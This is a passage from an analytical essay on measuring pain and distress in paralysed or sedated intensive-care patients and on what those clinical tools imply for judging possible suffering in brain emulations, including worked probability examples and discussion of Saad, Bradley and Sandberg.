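Observers also agree less during painful procedures, when agreement matters most. In *Validation Testing of the European Portuguese Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool*, agreement between two raters was at least 0.93 at rest but 0.39 to 0.60 during painful procedures. The ventilator item may be part of the reason. *Comparison of two behavioural pain scales for the assessment of procedural pain* notes that a nurse using BPS has to watch the ventilator's display and the patient's face and body at the same time.

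### Sedation and brain injury

Bonvecchio and colleagues studied 18 sedated patients, 12 of whom had not received a paralysing drug. In those 12, the average BPS score rose from 3.5 at rest to 4.1 during procedures such as suctioning the airway. Both scores are below 5, where Severgnini's moderate band begins. As with PAINAD, sedation may have reduced the patients' pain or only their ability to show it.

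Brain injury changes the signs of pain. Stiff muscles may result from the injury, so Gélinas and colleagues removed the "very tense" score from their adapted scale. They added tears and facial flushing, and gave a point for a lowered brow, which is common in these patients during painful procedures. They also dropped coughing, because clinicians had rated it irrelevant to pain.

With these changes, the median score during turning was 3 in conscious patients, patients with reduced consciousness and unconscious patients. Gélinas and colleagues count this as a strength, because the original CPOT often gave unconscious patients low scores. But it also means the score doesn't depend on whether the patient is conscious. Perhaps the unconscious patients felt pain, as some people have reported after waking from a coma, or perhaps the scale picks up reflexes. The researchers could not tell which,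 because only conscious patients could describe what they felt.

### What paralysis does to the scores

Suppose a nurse turns a patient twice, once before staff give a paralysing drug and once after, and the turn hurts just as much both times.

| Item | Before: BPS | Before: CPOT | After: BPS | After: CPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face tightens | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Arm bends to protect her side | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
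| Muscles resist | – | 1 | – | 0 |
| Coughs against the ventilator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6** | **4** | **3** | **0** |

The first pair of scores indicates moderate pain. The second pair is the best possible result on both scales, and she would get it whatever she felt. She can't resist the ventilator, so she appears to tolerate it perfectly. The nurse should write "not measurable" instead of 3 or 0.

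Bonvecchio's study shows how easily a wrong score can enter a record. Staff gave six paralysed patients a BPS score of 3 both at rest and during painful procedures. The team did this deliberately, to show the "misleading impression" that such patients give, and states that it left those scores out of the statistical analysis. Yet the averages for the whole group seem to include them. During painful procedures, the average rose by 0.6 points without the paralysed patients, but by less than 0.4 in the whole group. Including scores that were not measurements therefore makes the scale look less responsive than it was.

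Paralysis can also be partial. Two patients in Shahiri, Richebé and colleagues (2026), *Nociception and pain assessment during suctioning procedures in mechanically ventilated patients*, still had a paralysing drug in their bodies after surgery but could show some behaviour. A nerve stimulator, as in the forearm technique, can help staff tell whether a patient can show the signs on the scale.

Intensive-care researchers already distinguish patients who screen negative for delirium from those who cannot be screened. Gélinas and colleagues listed 74 patients as negative on a delirium screen, 20 as positive and 132 as "Not Measurable". Counting the last group as negative would have made delirium seem rare, even though most of the sample could not take the test.

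### Signals that don't need muscles

Paralysing drugs leave the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, sweat glands and pupils, able to respond to injury. Several monitors use these responses, and another uses the brain's electrical activity:

| Signal | How it works | What researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate and blood pressure | Both may rise during a harmful stimulus | Painful procedures and patients' own reports |
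| Pupil reflex | Sympathetic nerves widen the pupil | The need for pain relief during airway suctioning |
| Analgesia Nociception Index (ANI) | Mainly small variations in the time between heartbeats | Electrical test stimuli under anaesthesia |
| Nociception Level index (NOL) | A finger probe combines pulse, sweating and skin temperature | Surgical stimuli, painful procedures and patients' own reports |
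| qNOX | Electrical signals from the forehead | Whether anaesthetised patients moved when staff inserted an airway device |

*The perioperative brain–heart–immune axis* warns that such monitors are not interchangeable, because they use different signals and calculations.

Heart rate and blood pressure are the easiest signs to measure and the least useful. Devlin and colleagues say that vital signs are not valid indicators of pain and should only prompt a proper assessment. In Bonvecchio's paralysed patients, the average heart rate was 94 both at rest and during painful procedures. With only six such patients, all deeply sedated, this doesn't show that paralysis stops the heart from responding, but a nurse watching for a faster pulse would often have seen no rise. Heart rate and blood pressure can also change for reasons other than pain. *Variations of nociception level (NOL®) measurements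 during robot-assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy* lists blood loss, the patient's position and heart drugs among these.

The pupil reflex has a clearer link to harmful stimuli. *Essential Noninvasive Multimodality Neuromonitoring for the Critically Ill Patient* explains that stress and pain activate nerves that widen the pupil, and cites work suggesting that the reflex can predict who will need pain relief during suctioning. Since stress also widens the pupil, the reflex isn't specific to pain.

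### What the NOL index follows

The nociception level (NOL) index runs from 0 to 100, and values above about 25 count as nociception. A computer program trained on examples calculates the index from heart rate, heart rate variability, the size of the pulse wave, skin conductance and skin temperature. Under anaesthesia, the index distinguishes harmful stimuli from rest much better than any of these signs alone.

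Shahiri and colleagues tested the index on 39 ventilated patients. Its median value was 9 while a blood-pressure cuff inflated and 26 during suctioning. Eighteen of the patients were conscious and could rate their pain by nodding or pointing. Their index values rose with the pain intensity they reported, with a correlation of 0.65, but heart rate was not significantly related to reported pain.

Sixteen patients rated how distressing the suctioning was, and ten of them gave it at least 4 out of 10. These ratings barely correlated with the NOL index (−0.16). The sample was small, and some patients may have misunderstood the question. Even so, a normal NOL reading would be weak evidence that a patient was not frightened.

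The other 21 patients could not report anything. Suctioning raised their index too, but the index was not significantly related to their CPOT scores. The device failed to produce a signal in 9 of the 53 enrolled patients, and swollen or cold fingers caused trouble in several others. Critical illness often causes both, so the index may be unavailable for some of the patients who most need it.

In Bonvecchio's study, the Nociception Level (NOL) index rose from 9 to 33 during painful procedures in paralysed patients, and from 11 to 32 in patients who were not paralysed. This is the best evidence here that a body can register a harmful stimulus while the behavioural score stays at its minimum. But the team compared the index with whether a procedure was taking place, because they could not ask the patients what they felt.

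### A nociceptive response under anaesthesia

Nociception can occur without pain. For example, an anaesthetised patient's heart may speed up when the surgeon cuts, although she feels nothing. Pain can also occur without nociception, and Bonvecchio and colleagues give the example of people who develop pain after a stroke. A nociception index could therefore be high in a patient who feels no pain, or low in one who does.

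Bonvecchio and colleagues say that deeply sedated patients do not consciously experience pain. If so, a high NOL would indicate only bodily stress. But the researchers did not confirm that the paralysed patients were unconscious. The researchers relied partly on the bispectral index, which Devlin and colleagues also consider best suited to deep sedation or neuromuscular block. Paralysis alone can lower that index in awake people, so a paralysed patient with a high NOL and a low bispectral index might be unconscious with an active stress response, or awake and in pain.

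The qNOX index has a similar weakness. Leahu, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Intra-Operative EEG Monitoring for Nociception Balance Quantification*, explain that it mainly reflects how aroused the cortex is and how likely the patient is to move. It rises during suctioning in paralysed patients, but researchers validated it by watching whether people moved, which a paralysed patient cannot do.

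### Whether the indices improve care

Anaesthetists can use a nociception index, such as the nociception level index (NOL), to decide how much painkiller to give. In trials that Bonvecchio and colleagues cite, patients whose anaesthetists followed NOL reported less pain after abdominal surgery, and in some operations they needed less opioid. *A novel non-invasive nociceptive monitoring approach fit for intracerebral surgery* noted in 2024 that other studies had found no benefit and that nobody had run a large trial.

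Newer reviews are also cautious. *Emerging Nonpharmacologic Analgesic Technologies in Anesthesia*, from January 2026, says guidance by these monitors may help prevent chronic pain after surgery, but definitive evidence is still limited. Leahu's team reached a similar conclusion about qNOX. Most trials were small and measured drug use or blood pressure stability during surgery. In one, anaesthetists gave more opioid when guided by an earlier version of the index, while in another, they gave less when guided by qNOX. Neither change shows by itself that patients felt less pain. In one study, qNOX at the end of surgery did not predict how much pain patients reported in the recovery unit.

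### Operations on newborns

Newborns cannot describe their pain during an operation or afterwards. Into the 1980s, some hospitals operated on them with a paralysing drug and little or no pain relief. Doctors feared that strong anaesthetics would kill small, sick babies, and many believed that a newborn's nervous system was too immature to feel pain. The paralysing drug kept the babies still, so doctors did not see movements that might have challenged that belief.

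Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green tested the practice in *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987). Sixteen preterm babies received a paralysing drug and nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic gas, for an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart. Eight of them, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong opioid.

The babies who were not given fentanyl had much larger hormonal stress responses, including bigger rises in adrenaline and noradrenaline. Their blood sugar rose further, and they broke down more muscle protein in the following days. They also had more circulatory and metabolic complications after the operation.

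The trial showed that preterm babies respond strongly to surgery even when they lie still, and that the opioid fentanyl reduces this response. This gave doctors a medical reason to use fentanyl, although eight babies in each group were too few to measure its effect on complications precisely. The trial did not show that the babies felt pain, because fentanyl could reduce the hormonal response in a baby who felt nothing. But it did remove one argument for withholding pain relief, which was that surgery left such babies undisturbed.

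Doctors could act on this trial without settling whether newborns feel pain, because fewer complications were reason enough. That reason may not apply to an emulation. Software without a body cannot have circulatory complications, so the case for treating it would depend almost entirely on the chance that it has experiences.

### Recording "cannot be assessed" for an emulation

Nobody has used these scales or indices on an emulation, so what follows is inferred from their use in patients. As with PAINAD, if the emulation could not have produced a sign, an investigator should record that sign as "cannot be assessed" and give the reason.

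This affects any summary of the results. Suppose an investigator checks a set of emulations 100 times. The outputs are disconnected in 40 of the checks, and the score reaches the cut-off for distress in 6 of the other 60.

| How the investigator treats the 40 checks | Reported share with signs of distress |
|---|---|
| Counts them as "no distress" | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Leaves them out and says so | 6 of 60 (10%) |
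| Gives the full possible range | 6 to 46 of 100 (6%–46%) |

The first figure counts missing data as no distress. The second is accurate for the connected checks but may not apply to the others, since losing every output might itself be distressing. The last is the best summary of all 100 checks. Its width reflects how much the investigator doesn't know, and only reconnecting outputs or finding a tested internal marker could narrow it.

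Some emulations might be able to show only some of the behaviours that a pain scale scores. A virtual body that can grimace and move its limbs, but has no lungs or simulated muscle tone, could score at most 4 out of 8 on CPOT. If it frowned and guarded its side, it would score 2, which is below the usual cut-off of 3 but half of its maximum. Doubling the score to 4 would not solve the problem, because nobody has tested a cut-off for those two items alone. The investigator should report the two items separately and mark the other two as impossible to assess.

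### Stress signs that nobody modelled

Doctors can check a paralysed patient for a racing heart or wide pupils because paralysis leaves these responses intact. An emulation has only the bodily responses its developers built. If they fixed its virtual heart rate at 70 beats a minute, the rate would stay at 70 however distressed the emulation was. If they programmed the heart to speed up whenever certain simulated neurons fired, the heart rate would add no information beyond the activity of those neurons.

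A detailed emulation of a human brain might include the brainstem neurons that normally send commands to the heart and pupils. An investigator could record those neurons even if the emulation had no heart or pupils. Their activity might resemble a stress response, but the NOL cut-off of 25 would not apply, because it comes from sensors on human fingers. The investigator would have to find a new threshold while the emulation could still report its pain. Even then, the signal might track pain intensity but not fear, as NOL seems to do in conscious patients.

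Stress hormones affect a living person's brain as well as the body, so leaving them out of an emulation could also change its state. The emulation might be calmer than the person it came from, or it might stay frightened for longer because it lacks some process that normally ends the stress response. Nobody knows which, so the absence of a hormonal stress response in such an emulation is not evidence that it is calm.

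## From patients to emulations: what the inference needs

A doctor who sees a paralysed patient's pupils widen already knows that humans can feel pain, so she only has to work out whether this patient is feeling it now. Every clinical tool relies on the same premise, that the patient belongs to a kind that everyone accepts as conscious and that other members of that kind can say what they feel.

The premise gives doctors a reason to look for distress in a silent patient, a reason many lacked when they operated on paralysed newborns. It also gives researchers people on whom to calibrate their tests.

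No emulation belongs to a kind that everyone accepts as conscious. A human emulation might say that it was conscious, but a faithful copy of a human brain would say so whether or not it felt anything. The inference therefore needs another reason to think that an emulation can be conscious, and the most developed proposal relies on a thought experiment about replacing neurons.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

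The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley call their strategy Access Monitor Prevent. "Access" means knowing what a digital system experiences. To get it, they adapt David Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument, in which qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks:

1. A woman looks at a red apple and describes it. Scientists replace one of her neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did.
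2. They continue until her whole brain is silicon. Every chip does its neuron's job, so she behaves the same way throughout and keeps describing a red apple.
3. Suppose the silicon brain nevertheless has a very different experience, and sees green. Then her experience must have changed between two nearby stages, which differ in at most a tenth of the brain.
4. The scientists could build a switch between those two stages. As they flicked it, her experience would flip between red and green while she insisted that nothing had changed.
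5. A healthy, rational person would surely notice. So the silicon brain's experience is probably much like the original's.

The argument works only for large differences, because anyone might miss a small one. It is also weaker if her experience changes slightly at every stage, since no single flick of the switch would then change it dramatically. Saad and Bradley accept that they have shown only a rough similarity, but that is enough for their purpose, because an experience close to a comfortable person's is not suffering.

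Their formal conclusion is also conditional: if the digital system is conscious, its experience resembles the human's. This leaves open whether the system is conscious, but anyone trying to prevent suffering can accept that uncertainty, because a system that feels nothing cannot suffer.

From this they derive the "functional connectedness test". A system passes if the laws of nature allow a gradual series of replacements between it and a normally functioning human, meaning a conscious, rational adult whose mind is free of impairment, psychiatric disorder, drugs and implants. Nobody has to carry out the replacements. Developers would build an advanced system only if it passes, monitor its states, and keep it out of any state with the functional markers of suffering. These markers include reports, behaviour and whatever neuroscientists discover about the brain activity behind suffering.

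Most AI programs would fail, because their designs don't mirror a human brain. A faithful emulation of a healthy adult might pass, and Saad and Bradley take this as a moral reason to prefer emulation over other ways of creating digital minds.

### Where the argument stops

The clinical cases weaken the monitoring step, where Saad and Bradley assume that people do not suffer unless functional markers of suffering are present. This may be true of a complete list of markers, including brain activity that nobody has yet identified, but it is false of the markers hospitals use now, which would have missed the patient in the UK audit who was distressed but not in pain.

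Researchers also derived the existing markers mostly from people who could respond, and even in those people the NOL index barely tracked distress. An emulation with no outputs lacks words and behaviour, the markers that clinicians trust most. Only its internal activity remains, and nobody has validated internal activity as a sign of distress in people who can't respond.

Saad and Bradley mention a stricter version that they consider morally better, in which developers would let a system enter only states that clearly mark the absence of suffering. Investigators would then need positive evidence that a silent emulation was comfortable, and they would have to treat "cannot be assessed" as a reason to stop the run.

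The other difficulty is the human at the far end of the series. Many emulations have no normally functioning counterpart:

| Emulation | Nearest counterpart | Does the argument cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult, outputs connected | A healthy adult | Yes, if the emulation leaves out nothing important |
| Healthy adult, outputs disconnected | An awake, paralysed volunteer | Not as written, but a small extension might |
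| Healthy adult under a simulated anaesthetic | A sedated patient | No, because the patient's own experience is uncertain |
| Damaged or partial human brain | Perhaps a patient with a brain injury | No, for the same reason |
| Mouse or fly | No human | No |

The second row is the most promising. Saad and Bradley consider extending their test to people who are not functioning normally, provided that others can find out what those people experience. The awake, paralysed volunteers meet that condition because they could signal while paralysed and talk afterwards. An emulation whose simulated motor neurons fire without moving anything is in a similar position, so the inference from the volunteers to the emulation is a fairly small step.

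For the third and fourth rows, Saad and Bradley see no point in comparing a digital system with a human whose experience is inaccessible. That description fits most of the patients for whom doctors built these tools. The thought experiment is also less convincing for such patients, because it relies on a rational subject who would notice a change in her own experience. Someone half awake under propofol might not notice, or might notice and forget a moment later. Saad and Bradley leave extending the test to animals for later work.

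Early human emulations may also lack a counterpart. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation called Emma to show how developers might mistreat one. Her developers start with averages from thousands of volunteers' brain scans, and her processing is incoherent at first. Her brain-like architecture suggests that she can be conscious at that stage, but she differs so much from a normal human that this is unclear. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, her mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis, and after roughly another million she can think coherently.

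Emma is fiction, but developers who work by trial and error would probably run many broken emulations before a good one. The neuron-replacement argument would apply only to the good one. A developer who followed Access Monitor Prevent strictly could not run the broken versions unless they were too crude to be candidates for consciousness. Saad and Bradley do not settle how crude that is.

### Sandberg's principle

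Someone has to decide how to treat a mouse emulation or a broken human one before anybody knows whether it feels anything. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals, under which people should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge, *Great suffering software!*). The assumption holds "absent countervailing evidence", according to Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*.

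The best argument for the principle is that we may never have proof that emulations can suffer. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg predicts that people will probably not agree on whether software can suffer and says that there is no easy way to prove it. Waiting for agreement would mean running emulations without any protection. Unnecessary precautions would waste some of the developers' effort, but omitting necessary ones could mean that a mind suffers in every copy they run. The advice to consider pain relief even for brain-injured patients who show no awareness on any test follows similar reasoning.

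Caution also has drawbacks. Sandberg himself, quoted in BioEdge, worries that developers could end up maintaining many damaged human emulations as "patients" with no realistic chance of a cure. If it is wrong to switch off a human in the same condition, it is also wrong to switch off the emulation.

The principle can also demand too little. Ars Technica points out that even the strictest laboratory standards place few restrictions on research with invertebrates, so a fly emulation would gain almost nothing from equal treatment. A mouse emulation with no outputs is better compared to a paralysed mouse than to an ordinary laboratory mouse, which can squeal and run away. Sandberg did warn, in a talk that Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* describes, that an emulation might be unable to express its wishes.

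Sandberg gave Ars Technica two examples of what countervailing evidence would look like. If the emulation's electrical activity did not resemble the real animal's, the simulation would not be close. If it resembled an epileptic seizure, there would probably be no consciousness, although he found that case closer to something worrying. Clinical evidence gives reason for more caution, since people have reported dreams after ketamine and after periods of low brain metabolism. Abnormal activity is good evidence that an emulation is inaccurate, but much weaker evidence that it feels nothing.

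Sandberg also suggests virtual painkillers that leave out the signals corresponding to pain. Under Saad and Bradley's proposal, a developer could not delete an emulation's pain system, because the result would have no normal human counterpart and nobody could infer what it felt. Deleting it would also do nothing about the fear that troubled so many paralysed patients.

### Could an emulation be conscious at all?

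One argument that software might have feelings starts from widely held views, though some philosophers doubt that software can feel anything. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Tyler Bancroft's version, which holds that consciousness comes from the brain, whose cells process information and obey the laws of physics. Bancroft adds that mathematics can describe such cells to any desired precision and computers can solve the equations, so researchers must take seriously the possibility that a simulated brain is conscious.

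This establishes only a possibility. People disagree about whether consciousness is like a storm, which a computer can simulate in great detail without anything getting wet, or like a calculation, which a computer carries out when it simulates one.

In Sandberg's definition, which *Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes, an emulation has a causal structure "essentially the same as the original brain", with all relevant functions present. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, presses on the word "relevant". Which functions matter depends on what makes a mental state conscious, and he compares three theories:

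| Theory | What makes a state conscious | Could software reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order thought | The person has a thought about the state | Yes, in principle |
| Global workspace | The state is available to reasoning, speech and other processes | Yes, in principle |
| Biological | The brain's particular machinery produces it, including the exchange between electrical and chemical signals | Probably not |

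One argument for the biological theory, from the philosopher Ned Block, rests on a memory experiment. People briefly see three rows of four letters. If a cue picks out one row after the letters vanish, they can name three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can name only three or four of the twelve. Block concludes that people experience all twelve letters but can access only a few, so a person can be conscious of something without being able to report it. Other philosophers dispute this reading. If Block is right, even a healthy person's report leaves out part of her experience, so the reference standard behind every clinical test is incomplete.

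Mandelbaum adds evidence that a wiring map omits the effects of neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin, which can activate or silence an entire circuit. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can quickly make a person calm, excited or sleepy, probably without changing the wiring. This omission matters especially for distress, because mood and motivation depend heavily on these chemicals.

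The chemicals may matter only for what they do, in which case a more detailed emulation could reproduce their function. Mandelbaum calls this view "subneural functionalism" and thinks it may be his opponents' best reply, though it would put emulation much further off. The evidence also allows that the chemicals themselves matter, in which case no extra detail in software would help. Mandelbaum does not claim that this biological theory is true, only that it remains one of the few plausible options. His evidence is therefore strong against the 2024 fly model, which has no neuromodulation, and weaker against an emulation that reproduces neuromodulation.

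The biological theory also conflicts with the usual reading of the neuron-replacement story. If only living neurons produce experience, the woman's experience must fade or change as the chips go in, while she goes on describing a red apple. Saad and Bradley find it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about her own mind. A defender of the biological theory can reply that the scientists chose the chips to keep her speech the same, so her words don't show that her experience is unchanged. No experiment on her behaviour could settle this, because both sides expect her to say the same thing. Animals can't describe their experience in words, and Chomanski suspects that consciousness would be even harder to establish in animal-like emulations.

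### What a negative result is worth

An investigator who is unsure about all this can still calculate how much a test result should change their mind. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 silent runs of a human emulation, and 50 of them (5%) involve distress. A test detects 38% of the distressed runs, the same sensitivity that brain-based command tests had in visibly responsive patients, and gives a negative result for 98% of the others.

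These inputs are invented for this example. Nobody has measured any of them in an emulation, and the 38% comes from tests of command following, not of distress. The 98% also assumes that the test responds to distress rather than to missing outputs. The crossed comparison of connected and silent runs would have to confirm this first.

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 19 | 31 | 50 |
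| Not distressed | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 38 | 962 | 1,000 |

Half of the 38 alarms are correct, so a positive result raises the probability of distress from 5% to 50%. Of the 962 runs with a negative result, 31 are distressed, so a negative result lowers the probability only to about 3.2%. A developer could truthfully announce that 96% of runs had passed the test, even though the test had missed 31 of the 50 distressed runs.

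Odds make the imbalance easier to see. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, and a test result multiplies them by a fixed number:

positive result: 0.38 ÷ 0.02 = 19

negative result: 0.62 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.63

The odds of distress start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A positive result multiplies them by 19, which makes them even. A negative result lowers them to about 1 to 30.

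Reducing false alarms would not make a negative result more reassuring. With perfect specificity, 31 of the 981 runs that tested negative would still be distressed, again about 3.2%. Raising sensitivity to 90% would lower the probability of distress after a negative result to about 0.5%. With a sensitivity of 38%, a precaution worth taking before the test will usually still be worth taking after a negative result.

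### Two tests with the same blind spot

To find distressed runs that the first test missed, the investigator could apply a second test with the same sensitivity and specificity to the 962 runs that the first test cleared. If the two tests miss distressed runs for unrelated reasons, the second would catch 38% of the 31 that the first missed, or about 12.

Now suppose that 30 of the 50 distressed runs involve an emulation that can't understand language, and both tests use spoken instructions. Neither test can detect those 30, but each detects 95% of the other 20. The first test therefore detects 19 of the 50, so its sensitivity is still 38%. The second test detects the one run among the 20 that the first missed.

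| Why the tests miss runs | Extra distressed runs found | Still missed | Probability of distress after two negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated reasons | 12 | 19 | 2.1% |
| Both need language | 1 | 30 | 3.2% |

In either case, the second test also adds about 19 false alarms if its errors are unrelated to the first test's. When both tests need language, the second adds only one correct detection. More tests that need language cannot solve the problem. Even a test that was always right about emulations that understood it would leave 30 distressed runs among 980 negatives, or about 3.1%.

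The first test's sensitivity is 38% in both rows, so the investigator could not tell from that figure alone which situation they were in. The results from Bodien's patients suggest that the second row is not always the right model, because fMRI and EEG would have agreed far more often if a loss of language explained most of the failures. Retesting a patient can also help, because the next session may come at a better moment. But an emulated mouse will fail every test that relies on words, however often the investigator repeats it.

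To be useful, a second test would have to fail for different reasons from the first. One option is to measure whether a simulated painkiller lowers distress markers, which doesn't require the emulation to understand instructions during the silent run. Another is to save the emulation's state, reconnect its outputs and question a copy. This requires language, but it could find distress in an emulation that could not respond at the time.

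### Where the 5% comes from

The starting probability affects the answer more than a negative test does:

| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 83% | 14% |
| 50% | 95% | 39% |

Two people can agree on every detail of a test and still disagree about what to do next if they start with different probabilities of distress. Someone who starts at 0.1% will regard nearly every alarm as false, while someone who starts at 50% will still be worried after a negative result. Anaesthetists can estimate a starting probability by interviewing patients or asking them to move a hand kept unparalysed, but there is no comparable way to estimate one for emulations.

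The starting probability also depends both on how often the emulation enters a state that would be distress in the person it came from and on how likely it is that an emulation can feel anything at all. If 5% of runs enter such a state, and the investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that emulations of this kind can be conscious, the probability of felt distress in any one run starts at 1%. A positive test raises it to 10%, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.6%.

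Test results can change the 5% figure but not the one-in-five figure, because an emulation that reproduced the workings of distress and felt nothing would test positive just as often as one that suffered. However many positive results the investigator collects, this evidence alone cannot raise the probability of felt distress above 20%.

The second doubt also applies to all the runs together. On these figures the expected number of runs with felt distress is ten, but the actual number would be about 50 of the 1,000 if the emulations can be conscious and zero if they can't. A developer who is 95% sure of the biological theory should still allow up to a one-in-20 chance that they can. Running the emulation a million times would not change that chance, but if they can be conscious, about 50,000 runs would be distressing.
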